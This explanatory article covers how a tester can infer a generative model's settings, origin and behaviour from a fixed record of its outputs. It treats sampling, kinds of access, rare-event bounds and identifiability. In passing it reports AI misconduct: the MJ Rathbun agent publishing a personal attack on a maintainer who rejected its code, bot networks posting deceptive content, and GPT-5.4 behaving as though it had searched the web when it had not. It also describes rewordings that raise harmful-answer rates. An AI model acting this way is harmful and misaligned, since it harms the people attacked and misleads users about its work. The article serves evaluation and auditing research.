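# Inferring how a generative model works from a fixed set of its outputs

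## What the tester has and what there is to find out

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media after training on a large collection of examples. Testers usually learn how one works by sending it inputs of their own choosing and studying the outputs. Often this is not possible, because someone else may run the model, its developer may have replaced it, or only a file of its past output may survive. The tester then has a fixed record, which is a set of outputs, with or without the inputs that produced them, that the tester cannot add to by querying the model.

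Suppose a tester has saved the text and posting time of all 20,000 posts on a social media account, and believes that a language model (a generative model for text) writes them. The tester does not know which model it is, who operates it or what instructions it receives, and cannot query it.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, started from much the same position. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the results were irrelevant. In a sample of 100 accounts that they checked by hand, 76% probably belonged to people quoting the chatbot. But some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Through those links, they found 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet after one of the sites. They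 based all their conclusions about the model behind fox8 on the accounts' public activity.

### How a model produces a post

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software then converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

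p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A post of forty tokens takes forty such rounds, and its probability is the product of the forty probabilities along the way. The probabilities of all possible posts together make up the model's output distribution for that input.

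Temperature is one of the decoding settings, the rules that turn next-token probabilities into text. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.5, they become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, which makes the text more predictable. At temperature 2, they flatten to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, both k = 2 and p = 0.9 remove the last token and raise the other two to 73.1% and 26.9%. A tester could not work out which of the two rules the operator had chosen from any number of draws at this step, but might be able to from steps with a different spread of probabilities.

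A reader of the account sees almost nothing of the input. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator, followed by the message to answer, any earlier conversation, and any web pages or files the surrounding software has fetched. One such set of instructions became public in February 2026. An AI agent (a language model connected to software that lets it take actions) had been working under the name MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, rejected its code, and the agent's blog then carried a long personal attack on him. As he recounts in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the anonymous operator later released the file that defined the agent's personality, a page of plain English that included "Have strong opinions" and "Don't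 stand down".

Many current models also write intermediate text before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Software normally removes it before publication, so the 20,000 posts contain none. The operator may also have edited some posts, deleted others and written a few by hand. Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that a language model had written everything the fox8 accounts posted.

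Most image generators work differently. The common type, a diffusion model, starts from random noise. Over a series of steps, a neural network estimates which part of the noise to remove, until a picture remains. The text prompt steers each step. The settings include the random seed, which fixes the starting noise, the number of steps, and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers. A diffusion model does not choose words in sequence, so top-k and top-p have no direct counterpart, and generating a picture does not also produce a probability for it. Some image generators do build a picture from image tokens, one after another, and the description of text generation applies to them.

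### Kinds of access

The table runs from the weakest access to the strongest.

| Access | What it gives the tester | For the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Outputs whose inputs are unknown | The 20,000 posts |
| Logged pairs | Each output with its input, which someone else chose | The operator's log of prompts and posts |
| Logged pairs with probabilities | The same, plus the probability of each token at the moment of writing | A log that kept these numbers |
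| Resampling | New runs from a logged input, or from partway through an output | Fifty fresh versions of post 14,212 |
| Chosen inputs | Answers to inputs that the tester writes | A thousand test questions under the same system prompt |
| Adaptive and adversarial inputs | Inputs that depend on earlier answers, including a search for ones that produce an unwanted behaviour | Rewording a request until investment advice appears |
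| Internals | The weights (the numbers that training set) and the activations (intermediate values during a run) | A copy of the model on the tester's own machine |

The largest step is to resampling, because the tester can then make new data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which asks whether a developer can prove that someone else is using her model. In their query setting, she can prompt the suspect model. In their observational setting, she has only text produced from prompts she doesn't know, such as the post history of a social media bot. They call the observational setting strictly harder, since anyone who can query a model can also generate text from it, but text alone doesn't let anyone query the model.

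In practice, a stronger form of access may not provide everything a weaker one does. A log from March records how the model behaved in March, whereas resampling in October may reach an updated version that behaves differently. A tester who has the weights but not the system prompt lacks information that a plain log would have supplied. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) makes the same point about investigations after an incident, where one party may have the weights but not the training data, and another may have the transcripts but not the documents the system retrieved.

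Writers on AI auditing usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but "black-box" is a poor description of what a tester with a fixed record has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators, and the lowest also starts from black-box access to the model. The tester with 20,000 posts cannot query the model, and so has less access than either paper's lowest level.

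Cryptography offers a closer match. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) sorted attacks on a cipher by what the attacker has. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only encrypted messages and must rely on general knowledge, such as the frequency of the letter e in English or the likelihood that a letter opens with "Dear Sir". A tester with an outputs-only record is in this position, and relies on what is generally true of language models and on guesses about likely prompts. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has messages together with their encrypted versions, which corresponds to logged pairs. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker submits messages and examines the results. Diffie and Hellman described cryptanalysis as system identification, which is passive when the attacker merely knows the plaintext and active when the attacker chooses it.

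They also noticed that an outsider can sometimes approximate the active attack. For example, if a company sends a proposal to a competitor, the competitor may encrypt it and send it to its own headquarters. The tester could try something similar by replying to the account and waiting for a response, although the model would receive the planted message together with a system prompt that the tester cannot see.

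The tester is worse off than the codebreaker in two respects. Diffie and Hellman assumed that the attacker knows the general system and lacks only the key, but the tester may know neither the model nor the software around it. A simple cipher with a fixed key also turns the same message into the same ciphertext every time, while a language model that draws its tokens at random can answer one prompt in many ways. Even a codebreaker sometimes has too little text to identify a single solution. Diffie and Hellman give the cryptogram XMD, which under simple substitution could stand for "now", "and" or "the". A set of posts can likewise fit more than one mechanism.

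### Five things that "how it works" can mean

A tester who says they know how the account works could be making any of five claims, and good evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

The claim may concern settings, such as "The model runs at a temperature near 0.7, under a system prompt that tells it to pose as a retired engineer." Fox8 shows how outputs can reveal such information. Yang and Menczer collected 1,205 tweets in which the accounts revealed that a language model was writing for them, and inferred the likely instruction behind each. They traced 81.3% to requests for harmful, hateful or negative content, and 12.3% to requests beyond the model's abilities, such as browsing Twitter. The tweets are good evidence that the operator gave such instructions, but Yang and Menczer warned against reading the percentages as the operator's usual mix, since a malicious prompt is more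 likely than a harmless one to provoke a refusal.

A claim about origin, or provenance, names the model or training run behind the text, such as "The posts come from a fine-tuned copy of a particular open-weight model." An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Yang and Menczer inferred that fox8 used ChatGPT because some of the refusals named OpenAI. A provenance claim of this kind is correct only if the text has a single source, and it may have several. MJ Rathbun's operator reported switching between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see all the activity.

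A behavioural rule links circumstances to outputs, such as "When someone disputes a post, the account repeats its claim and adds a statistic." It does not explain why this happens, and the tester can check it by predicting posts they have not yet read. Some rules depend on circumstances that the outputs do not show. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, a team from the University of Zurich posted covertly in a Reddit debating forum. The team gave its language models the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were answering, which another model had inferred from that person's earlier posts. A tester with only the comments would have struggled to find the rule, because it depended on information from other people's posting histories. The team described the rule in a draft of its paper.

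Other claims are about what caused one output, such as "Post 14,212 insulted an engineer because the system prompt told the model never to back down." This implies that the insult would have been absent, or at least less likely, without the instruction. Shambaugh tried to answer such a question about the attack on himself. He gave a 75% probability that the agent had written and published it without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cited a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and research too fast for a person to have done by hand. He also noted that the operator's own post had curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggested that the operator had typed that post in a word processor and pasted it in. But the operator was anonymous and could have invented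 the whole story, including the personality file. The operator had published that file before Shambaugh gave these odds, which narrowed the question of cause. Still, even if the agent had acted alone, he could not tell whether the operator had written the combative lines in the file or the agent had added them while editing its own instructions.

The last kind of claim is about the network's internal computation, meaning its weights and activations. An example is "Before a post about money, the network forms a signal for whether the reader is a beginner, and that signal changes the choice of words." The 20,000 posts are only indirect evidence about such a claim, because different computations can produce the same text. Researchers normally test it with interpretability methods, which examine or alter the activations.

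### Who works from a fixed record

Outside researchers are the most obvious group, and their access to data has shrunk. One of the researchers behind the fox8 study writes in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) that X, formerly Twitter, ended free academic access and that researchers can no longer get the platform data they need to detect AI bot campaigns. They therefore cannot add to the data they saved earlier. Field records are still valuable because they can capture behaviour that laboratory tests miss. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may never emerge in controlled testing, even though a company's internal teams have the deepest technical access.

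Platforms have the posts and the account data but usually not the model. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that in August 2026 X announced it had found a network of 200,000 suspect accounts, 200 of which had posted cartoons and text attacking AI data centres. OpenAI had included the same illustrations in a June report about people who had used ChatGPT to make them. Matching X's record of where the pictures were posted with OpenAI's record of who requested them settled their origin more directly than any analysis of style could have done.

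Incident investigators often arrive after the system has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model traces the behaviour to corrupted fine-tuning data with high confidence. The firm, which has logs and prompts, reaches a partial explanation with medium confidence. The regulator begins with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm provides. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. The case illustrates their argument but does not test it, and they say nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a collection of real investigations.

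In court, a finding must also survive an opponent's challenge. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect evidence to be hardest to admit when the tester has the least access to the model. An opponent could argue, for example, that the model the expert examined may not be the one that produced the disputed text. They therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and retrieved material behind it. The regulator in their example has no such link, only transcripts and the version names that others reported, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

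## Checking the record: how it was collected and how much it covers

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the regulator did not receive a random sample of what the assistant wrote. Most fixed records similarly reach the tester through people who had their own reasons for keeping some outputs and dropping others. The tester needs to know those reasons before drawing conclusions about the model from the record.

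### How the record came to exist

People save screenshots of strange or offensive outputs but rarely of dull ones. A folder of screenshots can therefore prove that a behaviour occurs but is a poor guide to how often. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to classify a side effect as common or rare. The tweets that Yang and Menczer found by searching for a refusal phrase have the same limitation.

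Some outputs may also be missing because a platform deleted the worst posts before the tester saved the account, or because the operator discarded every draft in which the model refused. So if a behaviour is absent from the record, the model may never have produced it, or the outputs that showed it may not have been kept. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* handles this ambiguity by excluding, for each side effect, the studies that did not report on it. A tester can similarly rely on the periods in which they saved every post as it appeared. It also helps to know how many posts are missing. Suppose the account's counter shows 20,400 posts and the tester holds 20,000, none of which show the behaviour. All 400 missing posts could show it, so the tester cannot rule out a rate of about 2%.

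Even a record drawn from a developer's own logs can be incomplete. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, all from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan and other companies' software. They warn that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

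A record may mix several models, as MJ Rathbun's would, or several versions of one model. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during that period, which complicates the comparison. The tester should split the record by date and compare simple features such as post length, punctuation and the share of refusals. A sudden jump suggests a new model, prompt or operator. Without this check, an average over the whole record may not describe any of the models in it. If half the posts come from a model that gives investment advice 4% of the time and half from one that never does, the average is 2%, which is wrong for both models.

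Someone may also have corrected, shortened or translated the text, which matters most when the tester plans to study style. Even a word processor can change the punctuation, which is how Shambaugh explained the curly apostrophes in the operator's post. Reasoning traces need particular care because some providers display only a summary, and its wording and length may reflect whatever wrote the summary. Losing the trace may also make some behaviour harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues hid the traces from the model that graded outputs for deception and similar misbehaviour, their estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5 when the grader could read them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

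The last check is coverage, meaning which kinds of input are in the record and how often each occurs. The tester can count languages, topics and conversation lengths directly if the inputs were logged, but otherwise must infer the inputs, for example from the posts that the account was replying to. Coverage also depends on how people came to supply the inputs. WildChat, a public set of conversations, dates from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats, so it probably contains few of the things people would type only in private.

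### When a behaviour never appears

Suppose the record passes these checks, and the tester reads 3,000 posts without finding any investment advice. Dividing zero by 3,000 gives a rate of zero, but the true rate could be somewhat higher. To find out how much higher, suppose that each output shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that none of n outputs shows it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

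(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 3,000 clean outputs it gives 0.1%. At that rate, 50,000 posts would still include 50 pieces of investment advice.

The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, the behaviour would be absent from a record of this size less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, which would also depend on the tester's prior beliefs. A tester who wants a different confidence level can replace 0.05 in the derivation. At 99% confidence, for example, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility in confidence level for small early drug trials. If the behaviour appears once, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

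All of this assumes the tester would have noticed the behaviour. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who see a claim of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If a keyword search or an automated judge catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours one rate of harmful output over another. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, that result is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate, since about five would be expected at the higher one. But when the rates compared are 0.05% and 0.1%, the clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single harmful output would be stronger evidence for the higher rate than the clean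 result is for the lower. A clean record of this size is therefore good evidence about fairly common behaviour but weak evidence about rare behaviour. As Kaur acknowledges, the mathematics dates back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

### Outputs that resemble one another

The rule of three counts independent outputs, and outputs from the same prompt are rarely independent. If a prompt draws investment advice once, it will probably do so again. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

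n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than outputs from different prompts, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour. Suppose the 3,000 outputs came from 100 prompts, 30 from each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the record is equivalent to about 194 independent outputs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

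Kaur warns that the formula is only a rough guide here, because it corrects the variance of an estimated rate rather than the chance of seeing no cases. A beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own rate drawn from a beta distribution, is a better method. With the same figures, it gives a bound of about 0.75%, which is half the rough answer but more than seven times the uncorrected one. If ρ were 1, only the 100 prompts would count, and the bound would be 3%.

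If the behaviour never occurs in the record, the tester cannot estimate ρ for it. They have to use a value from a similar behaviour that does occur, or give the bound for several values of ρ. If the record contains only outputs, they also cannot see which posts share a prompt, but they can group posts by conversation, day or near-identical wording and treat each group as a cluster.

The choice of what to count can change the result considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test for false positives in an AI evaluation procedure. The test found none among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting each component once per test condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper presents the lower limit as descriptive only.

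Kaur finds a similar problem in the document Anthropic published with Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

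### Inputs that the record lacks

Suppose that one input in 10,000 always triggers a certain behaviour, and the rest never do. A record of 10,000 independent inputs would miss the behaviour with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The tester would need about 30,000 independent inputs to bring that chance below 5%. If the 10,000 outputs came from only 100 different prompts, the chance of a miss would be 99%. If the trigger is a secret phrase that appears in none of the recorded inputs, a longer record of the same kind would not help, and the tester would have to search for the phrase by sending inputs to the model.

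Every bound so far applies only to the mix of inputs in the record. Kaur gives the extreme case of a behaviour that occurs only on inputs that are very rare in the record but make up nearly all of the traffic in another setting. The record could contain no examples of the behaviour even if it occurs almost constantly in the other setting. Without some assumption that connects the two mixes, a record with no examples puts no limit on the rate elsewhere.

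When both mixes contain the same kinds of input, the tester can reweight the record. Suppose it holds 2,700 replies about politics, 3 of which insult someone, and 300 replies about money, 6 of which do. The overall rate is 9 in 3,000, or 0.3%. If the account's next audience will ask about politics and money equally often, the expected rate is the average of 0.11% and 2%, or about 1.1%. Each reply about money now has a weight of five, and each reply about politics a weight of a little over half. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the 300 replies about money. A standard approximation of the record's effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 1,080 outputs rather than 3,000.

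The weight for each kind of input is its share of the new mix divided by its share of the record, which means dividing by zero for a kind that never occurs in the record. If 5% of the new audience will ask about medicine and the record has no medical questions, the insult rate on those questions could be anything from 0 to 100%. The upper bound on the overall rate is then at least 5%, however many replies about politics and money the tester has.

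Reweighting by topic also assumes that people word their questions much as they did before. A record can cover a topic thoroughly and still miss a wording that makes a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways, then estimated how often several other models would answer harmfully. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the most dangerous rewrite, which meant much the same, it was 19%.

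Williams and colleagues tested how well misbehaviour rates measured on one mix of conversations predict the rates on another when the tester can resample. They cut real conversations off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the forecasts from these counts with the newer model's behaviour after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent ChatGPT conversations and by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a modest loss of accuracy given that the WildChat conversations were years old.

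Some forecasts were much less accurate than the averages suggest. At a rate of 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, but the forecast rate was 1.7. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between their test setup and the live product. For GPT-5.4, their method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, though it was usually closer for the rates that had changed most.

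### Forecasting behaviour rarer than any in the record

A single harmless output is weak evidence about how likely the model was to produce a harmful one. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, 313 harmful questions. When they generated one answer to each by always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

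*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these hidden probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test set. For each test question, it estimates the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour, then converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The paper fits that line and extends it to questions rarer than any tested.

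For example, suppose one question in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 has a p of at least about 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has a p of at least about 2%.

Their main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 questions, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Most of these results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a shortcut. In a smaller test with sampled answers, 75% of forecasts were right about whether any question would produce the behaviour more than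 half the time.

Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how much the forecast depends on this. It goes wrong if the line bends beyond the tested range, or if the later questions include a dangerous kind too rare to appear in the test set. When they tried it on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They address this by training the model until its failures become easier to forecast, which only someone who controls the model can do.

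Other methods need fewer samples but more access to the model. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight those answers to recover the original rate. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary repeated sampling, but it requires access to the weights. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also use activations to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though so far only in transformers with one to four layers.

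A tester with a fixed record can rarely use any of these methods. Jones and colleagues need the probability of a harmful answer for every question, and a log of only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote doesn't give that probability if the model didn't write the harmful answer. If the log also had the probabilities of the most likely alternatives for the first token of each reply, the tester could approximate the offensive-word score that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Having several outputs per prompt helps only a little, because thirty outputs with no harmful answer are consistent with a probability anywhere from zero to almost 10%, and the forecast depends on distinguishing prompts whose probabilities are far smaller than that.

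## What outputs alone can determine in principle

Suppose the record has none of these gaps. The tester has an endless supply of posts from one unchanging model, nobody has edited or deleted any of them, and every kind of input the account receives keeps recurring. The tester can then measure the probability of every possible post as precisely as they like, but several different mechanisms could still be producing the posts.

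### Identifiability

Statisticians call a property identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Write θ for a complete description of a mechanism, P_θ for the output distribution it produces, and g(θ) for the property the tester wants to know. The property is identifiable if, for any two candidate mechanisms θ and θ′,

P_θ = P_θ′ implies g(θ) = g(θ′)

Two mechanisms with the same output distribution are observationally equivalent. If even one such pair differs in the property, the outputs cannot identify it.

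A tester who knows nothing about a model's logits cannot identify its sampling temperature from text alone. Next-token probabilities depend on the logits and the temperature only through each logit divided by the temperature, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 2. A tester who knows the input and has a copy of the same open-weight model can compute the logits, which makes the temperature identifiable. Whether outputs can determine a property such as temperature therefore depends on which mechanisms the tester is willing to consider, as well as on the data.

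Identifiability also doesn't account for how much computation the inference takes. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) discusses a class of sequence models for which enough samples would determine the output distribution, but there is probably no efficient way to compute it from samples alone.

### The even process

The even process is a small machine with two internal states, A and B, that produces an endless string of 0s and 1s. In state A it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, so every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, as in 0110011110.

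A tester who sees only the symbols can find this structure by counting what follows each history. In 30,000 symbols, about 10,000 are 0s, and about 5,000 of those come just before a 1. Every one of these 5,000 cases of "01" then continues with another 1. Longer histories follow the same pattern:

| History | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 011 | 1/2 |
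| 0111 | 1 |
| 01111 | 1/2 |

The tester can now merge the histories that give the same probabilities for future outputs. Two groups remain, one with an even number of 1s since the last 0 and one with an odd number. These are the predictive states of the process, and here they match A and B.

A tester who looks back only a fixed distance would miss this. If only the last three symbols are visible and they are 111, the probability of another 1 is 3/4, because the machine could be in either state. A longer window fails in the same way when a run of 1s fills it. In real data, sampling error can also make two histories with the same future look different. When *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) tested two algorithms on output from the even process, one recovered the correct states and the other split them into too many.

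Now suppose we replace A with two copies, A1 and A2. Like A, each copy emits 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and a 1 leads to B. Whenever the original machine would go to A, the new one goes to A1 or A2 with equal probability. Starting from A, the original produces the string 0110 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8. Starting from either copy, the new machine can produce it by four routes, because either copy may emit the first 1 and either may emit the last 0. Each route has probability 1/32, so the total is also 1/8.

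Suppose a machine contains two identical copies of a model A and flips a fair coin to choose which copy generates each string. Every string then has the same probability as it does under A, because the two copies' contributions add up to that probability. This would also be true with a biased coin or fifty copies, so no amount of output can show how many copies there are or how the machine chooses between them.

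Another machine also produces the even process. After each 0, it picks a whole number k ≥ 0 with probability (1/2)^(k+1), then writes k pairs of 1s and a 0. It sets the length of each run of 1s before writing it, whereas the original machine chooses after each pair whether to write another. The two machines have the same output distribution, so a tester could not determine from any amount of output whether the machine plans ahead.

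### Predictive states and the machinery behind them

Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, generalises this result. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories h and h′ in the same state exactly when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

They call these groups causal states. The states and the probabilities of moving between them form the ε-machine of the process. They prove that it predicts as well as anything can from the past, that no equally good predictor uses less memory, and that it is the only one with both properties. The proofs assume that the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities do not change over time.

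A model's memory in bits is −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s) over its states s. The even process spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, which gives about 0.92 bits. With two copies of A, the three states are equally likely, which gives 1.58 bits. The additional two-thirds of a bit records which copy the machine is in, which is useless for prediction. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) explains that any other summary of the past that predicts equally well must be a refinement of the causal states, meaning that it may divide them further but can't merge them.

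The real machine may even have fewer states than the ε-machine. Consider a machine with two states, X and Y. In X it always emits 1, then stays in X or moves to Y with equal probability. In Y it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to X, with equal probability. After n 1s since the last 0, the chance that it is in Y is n/(n + 1), so the chance that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)). This chance is different for every n, so predicting the two-state machine perfectly requires infinitely many predictive states. The ε-machine is minimal only among what *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) calls unifilar machines, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. This machine is not unifilar, because a 1 emitted from X can lead to either state.

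The tester can learn which differences in the past affect what the account writes next. If its replies turn harsher after a second objection from the same person, whatever produces them must have some way to take the first objection into account. The posts are compatible with the model rereading the conversation, the operator's software keeping a file on each person, or a human taking notes.

Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory of causal states only in the weakest mathematical sense, that one kind of event regularly follows another, so these states are not causes in the usual sense.

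### Earlier arguments for the same limit

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who chooses the inputs to a sealed machine and reads its outputs. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one. If the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, and the machine can always get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment determines how it will respond to every future input. But no experiment can distinguish machines that respond identically to every input, such as two that differ only in how many copies of a state they have. A tester with a fixed record of outputs can't choose new inputs as Moore's experimenter could, and can't distinguish such machines either.

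The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about minds in 1981. He imagined a machine that converses as well as an intelligent person by looking up every reply in an enormous table, written in advance by a "very large and clever team" (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used such cases to defend the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters in Block's example, rather than its internal processes. The tester needs only the point that the table and the person could produce the same conversation by different means.

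The table is finite if conversations have a maximum length, but *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that its size grows exponentially with that length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 possible posts of forty tokens, so nobody could build a table that covered them all. But a table that only has to match an existing record is easy to build. For example, a program that stores 20,000 finished posts and publishes them on schedule would reproduce the tester's record exactly.

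Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, applied the argument to a dispute in psychology. Some researchers believed that people store mental images in a picture-like form, and others that they store them as abstract statements about what the picture contains. Anderson argued that an experiment never tests a form of storage on its own, only together with the processes that use it. Suppose one theory encodes a stimulus with a process E, transforms the result with T and produces a response with D. Let f be a function that translates each picture-like representation into a different set of statements, and f⁻¹ its reverse. A rival theory can then use

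E\* = f ∘ E,  T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,  D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where ∘ means that the process on the right happens first. When the three steps run in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, and the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus.

Anderson's example was an experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind turns a grid of dots upright in small steps. In the rival theory, it stores a list of lines and angles and changes one angle in equally small steps. If each step takes the same time in both, the theories also predict the same reaction times.

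He still saw value in behavioural evidence. If a theory fails to fit the data, it and every theory equivalent to it are wrong. He thought no existing theory fitted all the results on imagery, and that finding one that did was a better goal than proving one form of storage correct.

### Ways to narrow the candidates

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He claimed that the argument contained fallacies, including the assumption that a reversible function like f connects the rival theories. If a picture preserves details that a description discards, no such function exists, and the theories may predict different behaviour.

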